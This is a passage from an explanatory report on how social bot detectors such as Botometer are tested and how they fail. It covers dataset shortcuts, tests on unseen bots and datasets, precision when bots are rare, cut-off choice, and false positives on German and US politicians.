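They then examined 11 datasets that researchers commonly use to test detectors. For each one, they trained a shallow decision tree, which asks at most four yes/no questions about an account, and compared its performance with the best published result they could find. In a separate experiment, they trained a random forest on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots correctly identified and the share of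 humans correctly identified. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure.

| Dataset | Main source of accounts | Accuracy of simple rules | Points below best published model | Balanced accuracy when left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| caverlee-2011 | Trap accounts | 91% | 8 | 57% |
| yang-2013 | Network crawl; bots had posted malicious links | 96% | 3 | 62% |
| cresci-2015 | Purchased followers, volunteers, Italian election tweets | 98% | 1 | 83% |
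| cresci-2017 | Purchased followers, spam campaigns, people who answered a question | 98% | 2 | 84% |
| gilani-2017 | Sample of Twitter's live stream | 77% | 9 | 52% |
| midterm-2018 | US election hashtags | 97% | 1 | 77% |
| stock-2018 | Tweets about stocks | 80% | – | 56% |
| feedback-2019 | Accounts that users said Botometer had misjudged | 80% | 1 | 56% |
| rtbust-2019 | Retweets of Italian tweets | 71% | 22 | 53% |
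| pan-2019 | Earlier datasets plus new accounts | 92% | 3 | – |
| TwiBot-20 | Network crawl from 40 accounts | 82% | 5 | 55% |

The simple rules came within five points of the best model's accuracy on seven of the ten datasets that had a published result. Accuracy overstates how well they did on yang-2013, where 91% of the accounts are human and the rules' F1 score was 19 points below the best. Their worst result was on rtbust-2019, where the bot labels were based on retweet timing, which the simple rules could not use.

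A model trained on some datasets mostly did not work on others, which suggests that bots are not simply easy to recognise. On six of the ten datasets left out of training, balanced accuracy was between 52% and 57%. The best results came on datasets that shared accounts with the training data or whose creators had used similar methods. Models trained on only one dataset usually did no better than guessing on another, and some did worse. A model can do worse than guessing if bots are the busiest accounts in one dataset and the quietest in the other.

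The questions in the decision trees suggest that the models relied on how the accounts had been collected and labelled. In cresci-2017, the single question of whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" gave 98% accuracy. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account had replied to people who tweeted that word. In caverlee-2011, an account's creation date was an important clue because very few of the spam accounts had been created more than a month before collection began. In TwiBot-20, the only question was whether the account was verified, and the researchers had labelled all verified accounts as human.

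A detector can also use language as a shortcut. Hays and colleagues trained a decision tree to identify which of seven collections a spam account came from, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 75%, compared with about 14% for guessing. One clue was that bots promoting a candidate for mayor of Rome often tweeted in Italian, while the other spammers used English or posted only links. A detector trained on these collections could learn to treat Italian as a sign of spam.

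The tests across datasets may underestimate some detectors. Hays and colleagues used only four features (the numbers of followers, accounts followed, tweets and lists) because nearly all the datasets included them. They got similar results when they trained on one dataset and tested on another using every feature the two shared, but a detector with richer data might still do better.

### The dataset builders' reply

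Cresci and colleagues, who include creators of several of these datasets and of Botometer, criticised the study in a 2025 paper in *Social Science Computer Review*. They consider it unfair to compare a simple rule fitted to one dataset with a detector designed for many kinds of bot. They also object that Hays and colleagues drew conclusions about the whole field after testing only supervised detectors, and left out much of the earlier research on these weaknesses, which dates back to 2013.

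Biased datasets are arguably unavoidable. Bots usually belong to botnets, groups that one operator creates for a common purpose, so the bots in a group resemble each other. Nobody knows how many botnets remain undiscovered, which makes it practically impossible to draw a random sample of all bots.

This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can build a complete dataset of bots, but botnets don't explain the shortcuts that involve humans, such as the people in cresci-2017 having tweeted about earthquakes or every verified account in TwiBot-20 being labelled human. The complaint about unfair comparisons also has limited force, because Hays and colleagues use their simple rules to look for problems in the data and say they are not proposing them as detectors.

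Despite the tone of their dispute, the two groups agree that a good score on held-out accounts from a familiar dataset is only a rough guide to performance on unknown bots. Cresci and colleagues recommend having several annotators label accounts independently using published criteria, and recording degrees of automation instead of a yes or no. Hays and colleagues advise developers to train a simple model alongside any complex one, which can reveal whether the data contain an easy shortcut.

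### Mostly X, mostly English

Ng and colleagues surveyed 51 papers from 2015 to 2024 on bot detectors and found that 48 used data from X (formerly Twitter) and 43 used mainly English posts. Their list also includes Italian, German, Portuguese and Chinese, but not Spanish. A few of the detectors are meant to work in any language. The survey probably missed some work on other languages because it included only papers written in English. Rodič (2025), in *Social Media Bot Detection Research*, reviewed 49 publications and also found that researchers mostly studied X.

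The focus on English comes partly from how developers use the data they have. Ng and colleagues report that only about 40% of the users in a large public repository of bot datasets write mainly in English. This figure is rough, because some of their totals are much larger than the datasets' published sizes. One dataset with 518 labelled accounts, for example, appears in their results with 4,975 users. *RoGBot* (2025) tests its detector on only the English part of the multilingual PAN 2019 corpus.

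### Old accounts and the price of new ones

Cresci and colleagues warn that the accounts in a dataset probably predate its publication by a few years. New detectors often rely on even older data. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* and *MSM-BD* (2025) both use TwiBot-22, while *RoGBot* uses datasets from 2015, 2017 and 2019. Katyal trained a detector on similarly old data and also ran it on a public sample of 100 TwiBot-20 accounts, but only to inspect those with the highest scores.

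Collecting new data on the same scale has become expensive since X ended free access in 2023. TwiBot-20 contains 33.5 million tweets and TwiBot-22 contains 88.2 million. At X's 2026 price per post, downloading that many would cost about $167,000 and $441,000, not counting any charges for profiles or lists of followers.

Old datasets also become less complete. Some contain only account numbers, so researchers must download the profiles and posts again, and they cannot recover accounts that have since disappeared. Hays and colleagues left out two such datasets because so much time had passed. For two others, they obtained original files with at least 35% more accounts than the copies in the public repository. Papers that seem to use the same dataset can therefore be using different accounts. *RoGBot*, for example, lists 1,950 bots in cresci-2015, while Feng and colleagues list 3,351.

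A few newer projects look beyond English-language posts on X, including Matyjaszek's small Polish Reddit dataset and the detector described in *Bots into the Fediverse*. BotBuster's developers added support for more languages in 2025, but Ng and colleagues still tested it on the repository's older Twitter datasets. Zachary Schutzman, who worked on the Hays study, told Walsh that outsiders' work will remain limited until platforms give them better access to data.

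## Testing on bots the detector has not seen

Developers usually test a detector on accounts from the same collections they used to train it. Testing it on accounts that differ more from the training accounts gives a better idea of how it will do on next year's bots, or on a platform's Spanish-speaking users. The table lists six test designs, roughly in order of how large that difference is.

| Test design | What a good score supports | What can inflate the score |
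|---|---|---|
| Random split of one collection | The detector recognises other accounts from that collection | Bots from one botnet fall on both sides of the split |
| Cross-validation | As above, and the score does not depend on one lucky split | As above, or the developers chose features using all the accounts |
| Holding out a bot family | The detector recognises a kind of bot that it had no examples of | A closely related family stays in the training set |
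| Holding out a dataset | The detector works on accounts that other researchers collected and labelled | The datasets share accounts, or the developers chose the model by its held-out scores |
| Testing on later accounts | The detector keeps working as bots and people change | The same accounts or botnets appear in both periods |
| Testing on another platform | The detector relies on behaviour common to both platforms | The developers tuned it on accounts from the new platform |

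The problems in the last column are forms of data leakage, in which information about the test accounts reaches the detector before the test. Suppose a dataset contains ten botnets of 100 bots each. A random 70/30 split puts about 70 bots from each botnet in the training set and 30 in the test set. The detector can then do well by learning each botnet's quirks, such as the week in which its operator created the accounts. If the developer trains on seven whole botnets and tests on the other three, those quirks no longer help. Five-fold cross-validation has the same weakness as the random split, because each fold contains bots from all ten botnets.

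A leak can also happen before the split. A developer might use all the accounts to find the 20 features that best separate bots from humans, and only then divide the accounts for cross-validation. By that point, the test accounts have already influenced the detector's design.

### Leaving one botnet out

In *LOBO* ("leave one botnet out"), Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) measured how much detectors depend on having seen a botnet before. They trained a detector on humans and every class of bot except one, tested it on the missing class, and repeated this for each class.

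The researchers gathered more than 1.5 million bots in about 20 classes. The three largest were 357,000 bots that tweeted quotations from Star Wars novels, 500,000 "Bursty" bots that posted a few malicious links and then stopped posting, and 700,000 accounts flagged by DeBot, a service that looks for accounts tweeting in sync. The smaller classes included purchased followers, spam campaigns, bots caught by trap accounts, and bots that had attacked two journalists. To collect human accounts, the researchers started from one real user and traced whom that person followed, up to four steps out. This gave them over a million English-speaking accounts, which they assumed were nearly all human because people rarely follow bots.

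The first test was an ordinary one with a random 70/30 split, using up to 30,000 bots from each class and about 105,000 humans. The detectors used 30 features, such as follower counts and the number of links per tweet, none of which depended on the meaning of the words. The best detector was 97.8% accurate. It wrongly flagged 344 of 31,505 humans (1.1%) and missed 1,010 of 31,162 bots (3.2%). The three largest classes supplied about 86% of the bots, so the result mostly reflects those three. With 500 bots from each class, the best accuracy was 93.9%.

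The researchers then left out one class at a time, using 500 bots per class and repeating each test 100 times with different samples. In another experiment, they added a few bots from the missing class to the training set.

| Class left out | Recall with no examples | Recall with 8 examples | Recall with 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty bots | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| Bots that attacked a journalist | 90% | 91% | 93% |
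| Purchased followers, one seller | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| Fake followers from an earlier study | 87% | 87% | 91% |
| Accounts flagged by DeBot | 85% | 87% | 93% |
| Bots caught by trap accounts | 78% | 80% | 84% |
| Hand-labelled bots with about 100,000 followers | 66% | 67% | 95% |
| Star Wars bots | 62% | 96% | 100% |
| Spammers of paid mobile apps | 49% | 80% | 96% |
| A class the paper does not describe | 39% | 37% | 70% |
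| Spammers of scam links | 2% | 11% | 82% |
| Spammers of job offers | 2% | 85% | 99% |
| Retweeters of an Italian politician | 1% | 72% | 98% |

When the detectors were trained without examples of the class being tested, their average recall was 57.5%, but results varied widely between classes. They caught nearly all the Bursty bots and almost none of three other classes. They also did well on both fake-follower classes, possibly in part because each stayed in the training set while the other was left out. Training on one of the two classes of traditional spammers, who pushed scam links and job offers, did not help the detectors catch the other.

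Echeverría and colleagues are too harsh when they describe a similar average from their larger sample, 55%, as almost as bad as random guessing. The left-out tests contained only bots, so the figure is recall, the share of bots caught. A detector that catches 55% of unfamiliar bots while flagging 1% of humans is far better than chance. The researchers do not report how many humans the detectors flagged in these tests.

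The last two columns help explain why random splits give such high scores. Eight examples were enough for the detectors to catch 85% of the job-offer spammers, and a random 70/30 split of 500 bots puts 350 of them in the training set. The result also suggests that when a new botnet appears, labelling a handful of its accounts may be enough to find most of the rest. Labelling a few accounts would have helped much less with the bots caught by trap accounts, which probably came from many different operators.

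The LOBO tests don't measure how often a detector would flag people from a group it had never seen, which matters for comparing languages. The researchers left out classes of bots but never a group of humans, and the humans in both the training and test sets came from the same crawl of English speakers. To measure this for Spanish, a developer would have to leave Spanish-speaking humans as well as Spanish-language bots out of the training data.

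### A better score on the same botnets

In *How to Protect the Public Opinion Against New Types of Bots?*, Reubold, Escher and colleagues (2022) tried to build a detector that would do better on unseen classes of bots. They dropped features such as username length, which they thought might reflect only the habits of particular botnets, and kept 33 that describe an account's behaviour and other users' responses to it. They combined these with the text of the tweets, converted to numbers using BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets.

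They tested the detector on 20 of the LOBO bot classes, leaving each out of training in turn. It averaged 88.6% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for Echeverría's detector and 60.9% for Botometer. These averages are not directly comparable, because the new detector's tests were half bots and half humans, while the other two figures count only bots. The average for Echeverría's detector also covers only 11 classes. On those 11, the new detector caught an average of about 86% of the bots, so most of the improvement over Echeverría's detector remains. It caught 99% of the politician's retweeters, while Echeverría's detector caught almost none.

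Some of that improvement may come from flagging more accounts in general. The new detector's average accuracy and recall imply that it wrongly flagged 8–9% of humans, compared with 1.1% in Echeverría's ordinary test. It still missed nearly four in ten bots in two classes, one of purchased followers and one that had attacked a journalist. When Reubold and colleagues removed the tweet text, average accuracy fell to 71.9%. Much of the detector's success therefore depended on a language model for English, which may not help with Spanish posts.

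The Botometer figure averages very different results for different groups of bots. In Echeverría's data, Botometer gave a score above 0.5 to 99% of the politician's retweeters but to fewer than 3% of the Bursty bots. Its developers added a collection containing those retweeters to its training data in May 2018, so Botometer may already have been trained on them when it was tested.

### Training on some datasets and testing on others

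Holding out a whole dataset is usually a harder test than holding out a bot family, because the humans and the labelling method change too. Yang, Varol and colleagues trained a random forest on one dataset at a time, using 20 profile features, and tested it on each of the others (*Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, 2019). Some pairs of training and test datasets gave a very high AUC, but no dataset produced a detector that worked well on all the rest. For some pairs the AUC was below 0.5, meaning that humans tended to get higher bot scores than bots did.

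Swapping the training and test datasets could also change the result. A dataset whose bots were easy to detect was not necessarily good for training. The correlation between the two was only 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance.

To choose training data for BotometerLite, the researchers trained a detector on each combination of datasets and tested it on four others held out of training. The first row of the table gives each detector's AUC from cross-validation on its own training data, and the other rows give its AUC on the held-out datasets.

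| Test | Five selected datasets | All eight datasets | Botometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Self-declared bots and verified humans | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| midterm-2018 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| gilani-2017 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| rtbust-2019 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Cross-validation gave almost no indication that the last two results would be so low. Part of the drop occurred because those datasets are hard to classify even for a detector trained on them. When Yang and colleagues trained and cross-validated a random forest on each dataset alone, the AUC was 0.84 for gilani-2017 and 0.87 for rtbust-2019. Comparing these scores with the first column suggests that testing on unfamiliar data lowered the AUC by a further 0.16 and 0.27, respectively.

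The two scores of 0.99 are probably too optimistic. The researchers compared detectors trained on 247 combinations of datasets and chose the combination of five whose detector ranked best across six tests. Four of those tests were the held-out datasets in the table, so although the detector had never trained on those accounts, it was chosen partly because it did well on them. A fairer estimate would need another dataset that played no part in the choice. The detector also used verified status as a feature, but the researchers marked the verified humans in the second row as unverified so that it could not identify them by their badge.

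Detectors tested on unfamiliar datasets seem to err mainly by missing bots. With the best cut-off for each test, the selected detector's recall fell from 93% in cross-validation to 68% on held-out data, while precision fell only from 94% to 88%. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on each of four datasets and tested on the others: humans still got low bot scores, but many bots no longer got high ones. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) also found that detectors generalized better to new humans than to new bots. None of these experiments compared humans by language, however, so Spanish speakers might be mistaken for bots more often.

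The choice of test datasets can also change how large an improvement looks. Botometer's version 4 doubled average recall across six datasets, but when Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues pooled the datasets and removed duplicate accounts, recall rose only from 77% to 86%, and precision stayed at 70%. The average gives each dataset the same weight, although one of the six had just 27 bots. The researchers warn that it is easy to pick test data that make any method look bad.

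Two of the datasets shared bots with version 4's training data, so the researchers also retrained it without those bots. It still had F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.80 on the two datasets, which suggests that the overlap was not the main reason it did well on them.

### What a TwiBot-22 score measures

Feng and colleagues used the easiest of the six designs to compare 35 detectors on TwiBot-22 and eight other datasets. They randomly assigned 70% of each dataset to training, 20% to tuning and 10% to testing. Scores on TwiBot-22 averaged 2.7% lower than on TwiBot-20. Because the researchers retrained the detectors for each dataset, the difference suggests that TwiBot-22 is somewhat harder to learn, but it is weak evidence of how well a detector trained on one dataset would perform on the other.

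The labels also limit what a high score can mean. A detector that always agreed with the experts would score only about 90.5% on TwiBot-22, because that is how often the experts agreed with the labels. A detector that scored 95% would have to reproduce some of the labelling software's mistakes. A program that classified every account in TwiBot-22 as human would match 86% of the labels but detect no bots.

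Random splits also cause a problem for graph models. TwiBot-22 was collected by crawling a network, so a random split puts some connected accounts in the training set and others in the test set. A graph model may then classify a test account partly from neighbours whose labels were used in training. This test is realistic for a platform that has already labelled much of its network, but not for someone investigating a community with no labelled accounts.

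### Later accounts and other platforms

A clean test over time would train a detector on accounts collected before a certain date and test it on accounts that the same researchers collected later and labelled in the same way. Most of the evidence does not meet this standard. Cresci describes a detector that Chao Yang and others built between 2011 and 2013 for bots that had evolved to look more popular and credible. It worked on those bots but failed on the ones that spread from 2016 onwards.

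In an experiment with hundreds of social media users, participants also had trouble with newer bots, recognising only 24% of them compared with 91% of older ones. Twitter had removed 60% of the older bots and 5% of the newer ones. The newer bots were also a different type, designed to imitate people, so these figures do not isolate the effect of time. They still suggest that a detector tested only on old spam bots may do much worse on current ones.

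Accounts can also change after they are labelled. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues looked at 332 accounts that were labelled human and that version 4's method, but not version 3, scored as likely bots. They inspected 50 of these and found that most of the labels were out of date because the accounts had been inactive for years, were now posting spam, or were controlled by third-party apps. Unless researchers check old labels before a test, they will count some correct bot detections as false positives.

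A detector moved to another platform may also lack data it needs. One trained on Twitter may need the share of posts that are retweets, or the number of public lists that include an account, and another site may have no equivalent. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) identifies missing data as one of two main obstacles to using a detector on new datasets. The other is that bots, topics, platforms and collection methods differ between datasets, even when the same data are available.

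All the experiments in this section used Twitter accounts. Reubold and colleagues suggest that behavioural detection could work well on Facebook, where users can take more kinds of action, but they did not test this. For accounts unlike a detector's training data, *Social Bots* recommends training a new detector on a labelled batch of bots and humans from the setting where it will be used. Even a small labelled batch would let someone working with Spanish accounts check a detector trained on English accounts before relying on it.

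### Checking a claimed accuracy

A few questions help to show how much a claimed accuracy means, such as TRACE-Bot's 98.5% on the Fox8-23 dataset.

| Question | TRACE-Bot on Fox8-23 |
|---|---|
| Which accounts did the developers keep for the test? | A random fifth of the same dataset |
| Could related bots be on both sides? | Yes; about 684 of the 1,140 bots were in the training set, and the split did not keep botnets together |
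| Did the bots and humans come from the same source and period? | No; the human accounts came from collections made years earlier |
| Did the developers tune the detector on the test accounts? | No; they set aside a separate fifth for tuning |
| How large was the test? | 456 accounts with seven errors, so the true accuracy on similar accounts could plausibly be from 97% to 99% |
| Did the test include another language? | No; the dataset is in English |

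The result is good evidence that TRACE-Bot can distinguish other bots like these from other human accounts like these older ones. To use it on Spanish-language accounts, a developer would need to test it again on bots from botnets absent from the training data and on accounts of Spanish-speaking humans from the same period as the bots.

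## Setting a cut-off when most accounts are human

Test sets for bot detectors often contain about as many bots as humans. On a real platform humans usually far outnumber bots, so a detector with the same recall and false positive rate will wrongly flag many more people for each bot it catches.

### Precision depends on the bot share

Suppose someone runs a detector on N accounts, and a share b of them are bots. The detector catches a share r of the bots (its recall) and flags a share f of the humans (its false positive rate). It therefore catches N × b × r bots and wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × f humans. Precision is the number of bots caught divided by the total number of accounts flagged, and N cancels out:

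precision = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Take 10,000 accounts of which 5% are bots, and a detector with a recall of 86% and a false positive rate of 4%. It catches 430 of the 500 bots and flags 380 of the 9,500 humans. Its precision is 430 ÷ 810, or 53%, so nearly half of the flagged accounts belong to people. The same detector looks much better where bots are common:

| Bot share | Bots caught | Humans flagged | Precision |
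|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,300 | 200 | 96% |
| 15% | 1,290 | 340 | 79% |
| 5% | 430 | 380 | 53% |
| 1% | 86 | 396 | 18% |

If 5% of accounts are bots and the false positive rate doubles from 4% to 8%, the detector wrongly flags 760 people, and precision falls from 53% to 36%. Accuracy falls only from 95.5% to 91.7%. Improving recall changes precision much less. A detector that caught all 500 bots and still flagged 4% of humans would have a precision of 57%.

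Suppose the false positive rate is 4% for people who post in English and 8% for people who post in Spanish, with 5% bots in both groups. Humans would make up 47% of the flagged English-language accounts and 64% of the flagged Spanish-language ones.

### Correcting a count of bots

Many researchers estimate how common bots are by counting the accounts a detector flags. In the example above, they would count 810 bots instead of 500 and report a bot share of 8.1%. If there were no bots, they would still report 4%.

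The bias also affects comparisons. With the two false positive rates above, the estimated bot share would be 8.1% for English and 11.9% for Spanish, even though the true share is 5% in both. *BotPercent* (2023), which estimates bot shares in the political communities of different countries, reports the highest share in the United States and generally above-average shares in English-speaking countries. The difference may be real, but a detector that missed more bots in other languages could produce the same pattern.

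A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the count. The flagged share, q, is made up of caught bots and flagged humans, so q = b × r + (1 − b) × f. Solving for the bot share gives:

b = (q − f) ÷ (r − f)

In the example, (0.081 − 0.04) ÷ (0.86 − 0.04) = 0.05, which is the true share. The error rates must come from accounts like the ones being counted. Correcting the Spanish count with the English rate of 4% would give 9.6%, nearly twice the true share.

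Another way to estimate the number of bots is to check a random sample of flagged accounts and a random sample of unflagged ones by hand, then scale up the count from each. This method doesn't need error rates measured elsewhere. But bots are so rare among the unflagged accounts (70 of 9,190 in the example) that a sample of 200 would probably contain only one or two, and each one found would add about 46 bots to the estimate.

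### Calibrated scores and Botometer's CAP

The common cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7 are hard to interpret without knowing how a score relates to the chance that an account is a bot. Botometer's raw score, the fraction of decision trees that classify an account as a bot, was especially confusing because most accounts scored near the middle of the scale. Yang and colleagues explain that this made most classifications seem uncertain.

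Version 3 of Botometer, launched in May 2018, therefore added calibrated scores. A score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the accounts that score 0.8 are bots. The developers used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the labelled accounts:

calibrated score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A × raw score + B))

The fitting procedure sets A and B to match the labels as closely as possible. The accounts stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change.

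Roughly half of the accounts in Botometer's training data were bots, so a calibrated score of 0.8 means an 80% chance only where half of the accounts are bots. For another bot share b, the chance that an account with calibrated score s is a bot is:

b × s ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − s))

If 5% of accounts are bots, an account that scores 0.8 has a 17% chance of being a bot, and one that scores 0.7 has an 11% chance. An account that scores 0.5 has a 5% chance, the same as an account picked at random.

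Botometer's Complete Automation Probability (CAP), also introduced in version 3, includes this adjustment. The developers fitted curves showing how common each score S was among the bots and among the humans in their labelled data. They then applied Bayes' theorem, assuming that 15% of accounts are bots:

CAP = 0.15 × P(S | bot) ÷ (0.15 × P(S | bot) + 0.85 × P(S | human))

The CAP is only right if roughly 15% of the accounts being checked are bots. Yang and colleagues note that a sample of suspicious accounts would need a higher figure. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) counts accounts with a CAP above 0.65 as bots, a cut-off chosen to limit false positives without losing too much of the sample. If only 5% of the accounts were bots, an account with a CAP of 0.65 would have a 36% chance of being a bot.

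The 15% is the upper end of an estimate by Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017). In *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, they used an earlier version of the same detector to estimate that 9–15% of accounts were bots. They scored about 14 million English-speaking accounts that had tweeted at least 200 times in total and 90 times in three months. The estimate therefore does not cover less active accounts or accounts that post in Spanish.

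The estimate is also uncertain for the accounts it does cover. Four volunteers labelled 3,000 accounts, and pairs of them agreed on 75% of the accounts they both judged. Measured against these labels, the researchers' first model had an estimated accuracy of 86% across the whole population. It would have misjudged about 14 accounts in every 100, which is roughly the number of bots the researchers were trying to count. An estimate like this can still be close to the truth if the number of humans wrongly flagged is similar to the number of bots missed.

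The term "false positive rate" also causes confusion. In *Botometer 101*, Yang and colleagues describe the CAP as the chance that an account with a given score or higher is a bot. When the CAP is 90%, they call the remaining 10% the "false positive rate". That 10% is the share of flagged accounts that are human, or 1 minus precision. The standard false positive rate is the share of human accounts that are flagged, so a rate of 10% would mean flagging 950 of the 9,500 humans in the earlier example.

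### Choosing a cut-off by the cost of each error

Let F be the cost of wrongly flagging a person and M the cost of missing a bot. If an account has a probability p of being a bot, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and clearing it has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is therefore the better choice when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

The cut-off is a 50% chance of being a bot if wrongly flagging a person is as bad as missing a bot, and 91% if it is ten times as bad.

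The next table applies this to 10,000 accounts, 500 of which are bots. The error rates are invented, and the 0.5 row is the example above.

| Cut-off | Recall | False positive rate | Bots missed | Humans flagged | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 12% | 25 | 1,140 | 1,615 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 4% | 70 | 380 | 810 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 1.4% | 125 | 133 | 508 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.2% | 300 | 19 | 219 |

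A team choosing accounts for human review might decide that missing a bot is 20 times as bad as wasting a reviewer's time on a person. The weighted error total at a cut-off of 0.3 is then 25 × 20 + 1,140 = 1,640, the lowest of the four. A platform that locks accounts automatically might consider locking out a person ten times as bad as missing a bot. Its lowest total is 300 + 19 × 10 = 490, at a cut-off of 0.9, compared with 11,425 at 0.3.

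At a cut-off of 0.7, the detector flags 508 accounts, close to the actual total of 500 bots. The totals are close only because the 133 humans it flags nearly offset the 125 bots it misses. If the bot share were 1%, the same cut-off would flag about 214 accounts when there were only 100 bots, so correcting the count is safer than relying on the errors to cancel.

Pew Research Center chose its cut-off to estimate the share of tweeted links that came from bots. In a study of 1.2 million such links, its researchers labelled some of the accounts by hand and found that a Botometer cut-off of 0.43 gave the fewest errors overall. They then estimated that suspected bots had shared 66% of the links. Some readers tested their own accounts and scored above 0.43. Stefan Wojcik, one of the researchers, replied that the cut-off was meant for an overall estimate, and that they might have focused more on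 avoiding false positives if they had wanted to judge individuals.

*Brexit and bots* (2021) uses a cut-off that labels about 7% of users as bots. A cut-off set to flag a fixed percentage of users can't measure how common bots are, because the researcher chooses that percentage in advance. It can still help to show change over time, and the study's finding that bots became more common on certain days held for cut-offs that flagged from the top 1% to the top 10% of users.

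Other results are less stable. In a *Botometer 101* example using cashtags, which mark tweets about a particular stock or currency, the result reverses when the cut-off rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

### Botometer on English and German accounts

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested how well version 3 of Botometer worked with cut-offs that social scientists had used. They collected five datasets, which contained 4,134 usable accounts:

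- 516 members of the German parliament
- 502 members of the US Congress
- 928 openly labelled bots, most of which posted in English
- 27 German-language bots
- 699 bots and 1,462 humans from the accounts that Varol and colleagues had labelled, which were also part of Botometer's training data

The researchers chose politicians and self-declared bots because people can easily tell them apart. From 3 March to 2 June 2019, a script requested every account's scores once a day, which produced 374,724 valid results. They then averaged each account's scores and calculated the AUC for several combinations of humans and bots.

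| Accounts compared | AUC, language-independent score | AUC, English score |
|---|---|---|
| US politicians and mostly English bots | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| German politicians and mostly English bots | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| German politicians and German bots | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Varol and colleagues' accounts | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| All five datasets | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The first two rows use the same bots, so the difference between them comes entirely from the politicians. Even Botometer's score that ignores wording rated German politicians as more bot-like, so leaving out the English-based features was not enough to make the detector work equally well for both groups.

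The English score did worse than the language-independent score on German politicians and German bots, as its developers would expect. But there were only 27 German bots, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then estimated how the detector would perform on a population with 15% bots. They randomly drew 100,000 accounts from each combination, including 15,000 bots, allowing repeats. They tested two cut-offs from published studies: a score of 0.76, which is unusually strict, and a CAP of 0.25.

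| Accounts | Cut-off | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five datasets | Score of 0.76 | 59% | 20% |
| German politicians and mostly English bots | Score of 0.76 | 24% | 10% |
| All five datasets | CAP of 0.25 | 55% | 29% |
| German politicians and mostly English bots | CAP of 0.25 | 30% | 18% |

Even with the strict score cut-off, about three-quarters of the accounts flagged in the German test were human, and the detector missed 90% of the bots. The precision and recall imply a false positive rate of between 5% and 6%, which is consistent with Botometer wrongly flagging 27 of 516 German politicians. Most flagged accounts were human despite this small rate because the detector caught so few bots. If bots made up 5% of accounts instead of 15%, with the same error rates, precision would be about 9%.

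Botometer's developers suggested that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 by hand and found one that might qualify, because its owner had set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter automatically. Most of the others had been inactive during the three months. Inactivity may therefore explain much of the difference between the German and US politicians, and the study cannot separate the effect of inactivity from the effects of language or country.

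The daily scores of many accounts also crossed the cut-off at least once in three months, so a study's list of bots could depend on the day the researchers ran the detector.

| Accounts | Crossed a score of 0.76 | Crossed a CAP of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly English bots | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| German bots | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Varol and colleagues' bots | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| German politicians | 7.4% | 10.7% |
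| Varol and colleagues' humans | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| US politicians | 0.6% | 1.0% |

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledge that version 4, released shortly before they published, performed better overall. According to *Social Bots*, the developers added the politicians and new bots from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's study to version 4's training data, so a good score on those accounts would no longer be independent evidence of its accuracy.

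### Gallwitz and Kreil's checks of known humans

The computer scientist Florian Gallwitz and the data journalist Michael Kreil argued that nobody had shown that political social bots existed at all. In *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, they ran Botometer on groups of people whose identities were known, and counted any account that scored above 2.5 out of 5 (equivalent to 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1) as a bot.

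| Group | Flagged as bots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the German parliament | 60 of 515 | 12% |
| Nobel laureates | 7 of 68 | 10% |
| Staff of the German press agency dpa | about 131 of 396 | 33% |

A moderately strict cut-off would have avoided flagging many of these people. In a test from the same year, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's stricter cut-off of 0.76 flagged 27 German parliamentarians, fewer than half as many.

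Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, report that Botometer flagged 47% of members of the US Congress in April 2018 but only 0.4% in May 2019. They suspect that the developers added these politicians to the training data between those dates. If so, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's results for US politicians overstate Botometer's accuracy on English accounts.

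An earlier study that used Botometer with a cut-off of 0.76 reported that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were social bots. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated it in May 2019 with 521,991 followers and the same cut-off, and Botometer flagged 51.8%. At a cut-off of 0.5, it flagged 67%. They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts, spread evenly through the list, and judged none to be a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once.

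Researchers studying tweets about vaccines used a cut-off of 0.5 and counted about 198,000 bots among 5.1 million accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil obtained the list of accounts counted as bots, selected 132 and could examine 121. They found five automated accounts, including a feed of job openings, and 116 run by people with no sign of automation, including a paediatrician and a former director at the World Health Organization.

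They conclude that Botometer has little or no value for measuring how common bots are. They reason that choosing a cut-off amounts to assuming a bot share, which is what the researcher wants to measure. This is a good argument against using the raw count of flagged accounts as the estimate, but researchers can avoid the circular reasoning by measuring the error rates on a hand-checked sample of the same population.

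### The Botometer team's reply

In reply, Cresci and colleagues, some of whom built Botometer, object that social media teams manage public figures' accounts. That may apply to many politicians, but it is a less convincing explanation for a third of a press agency's staff.

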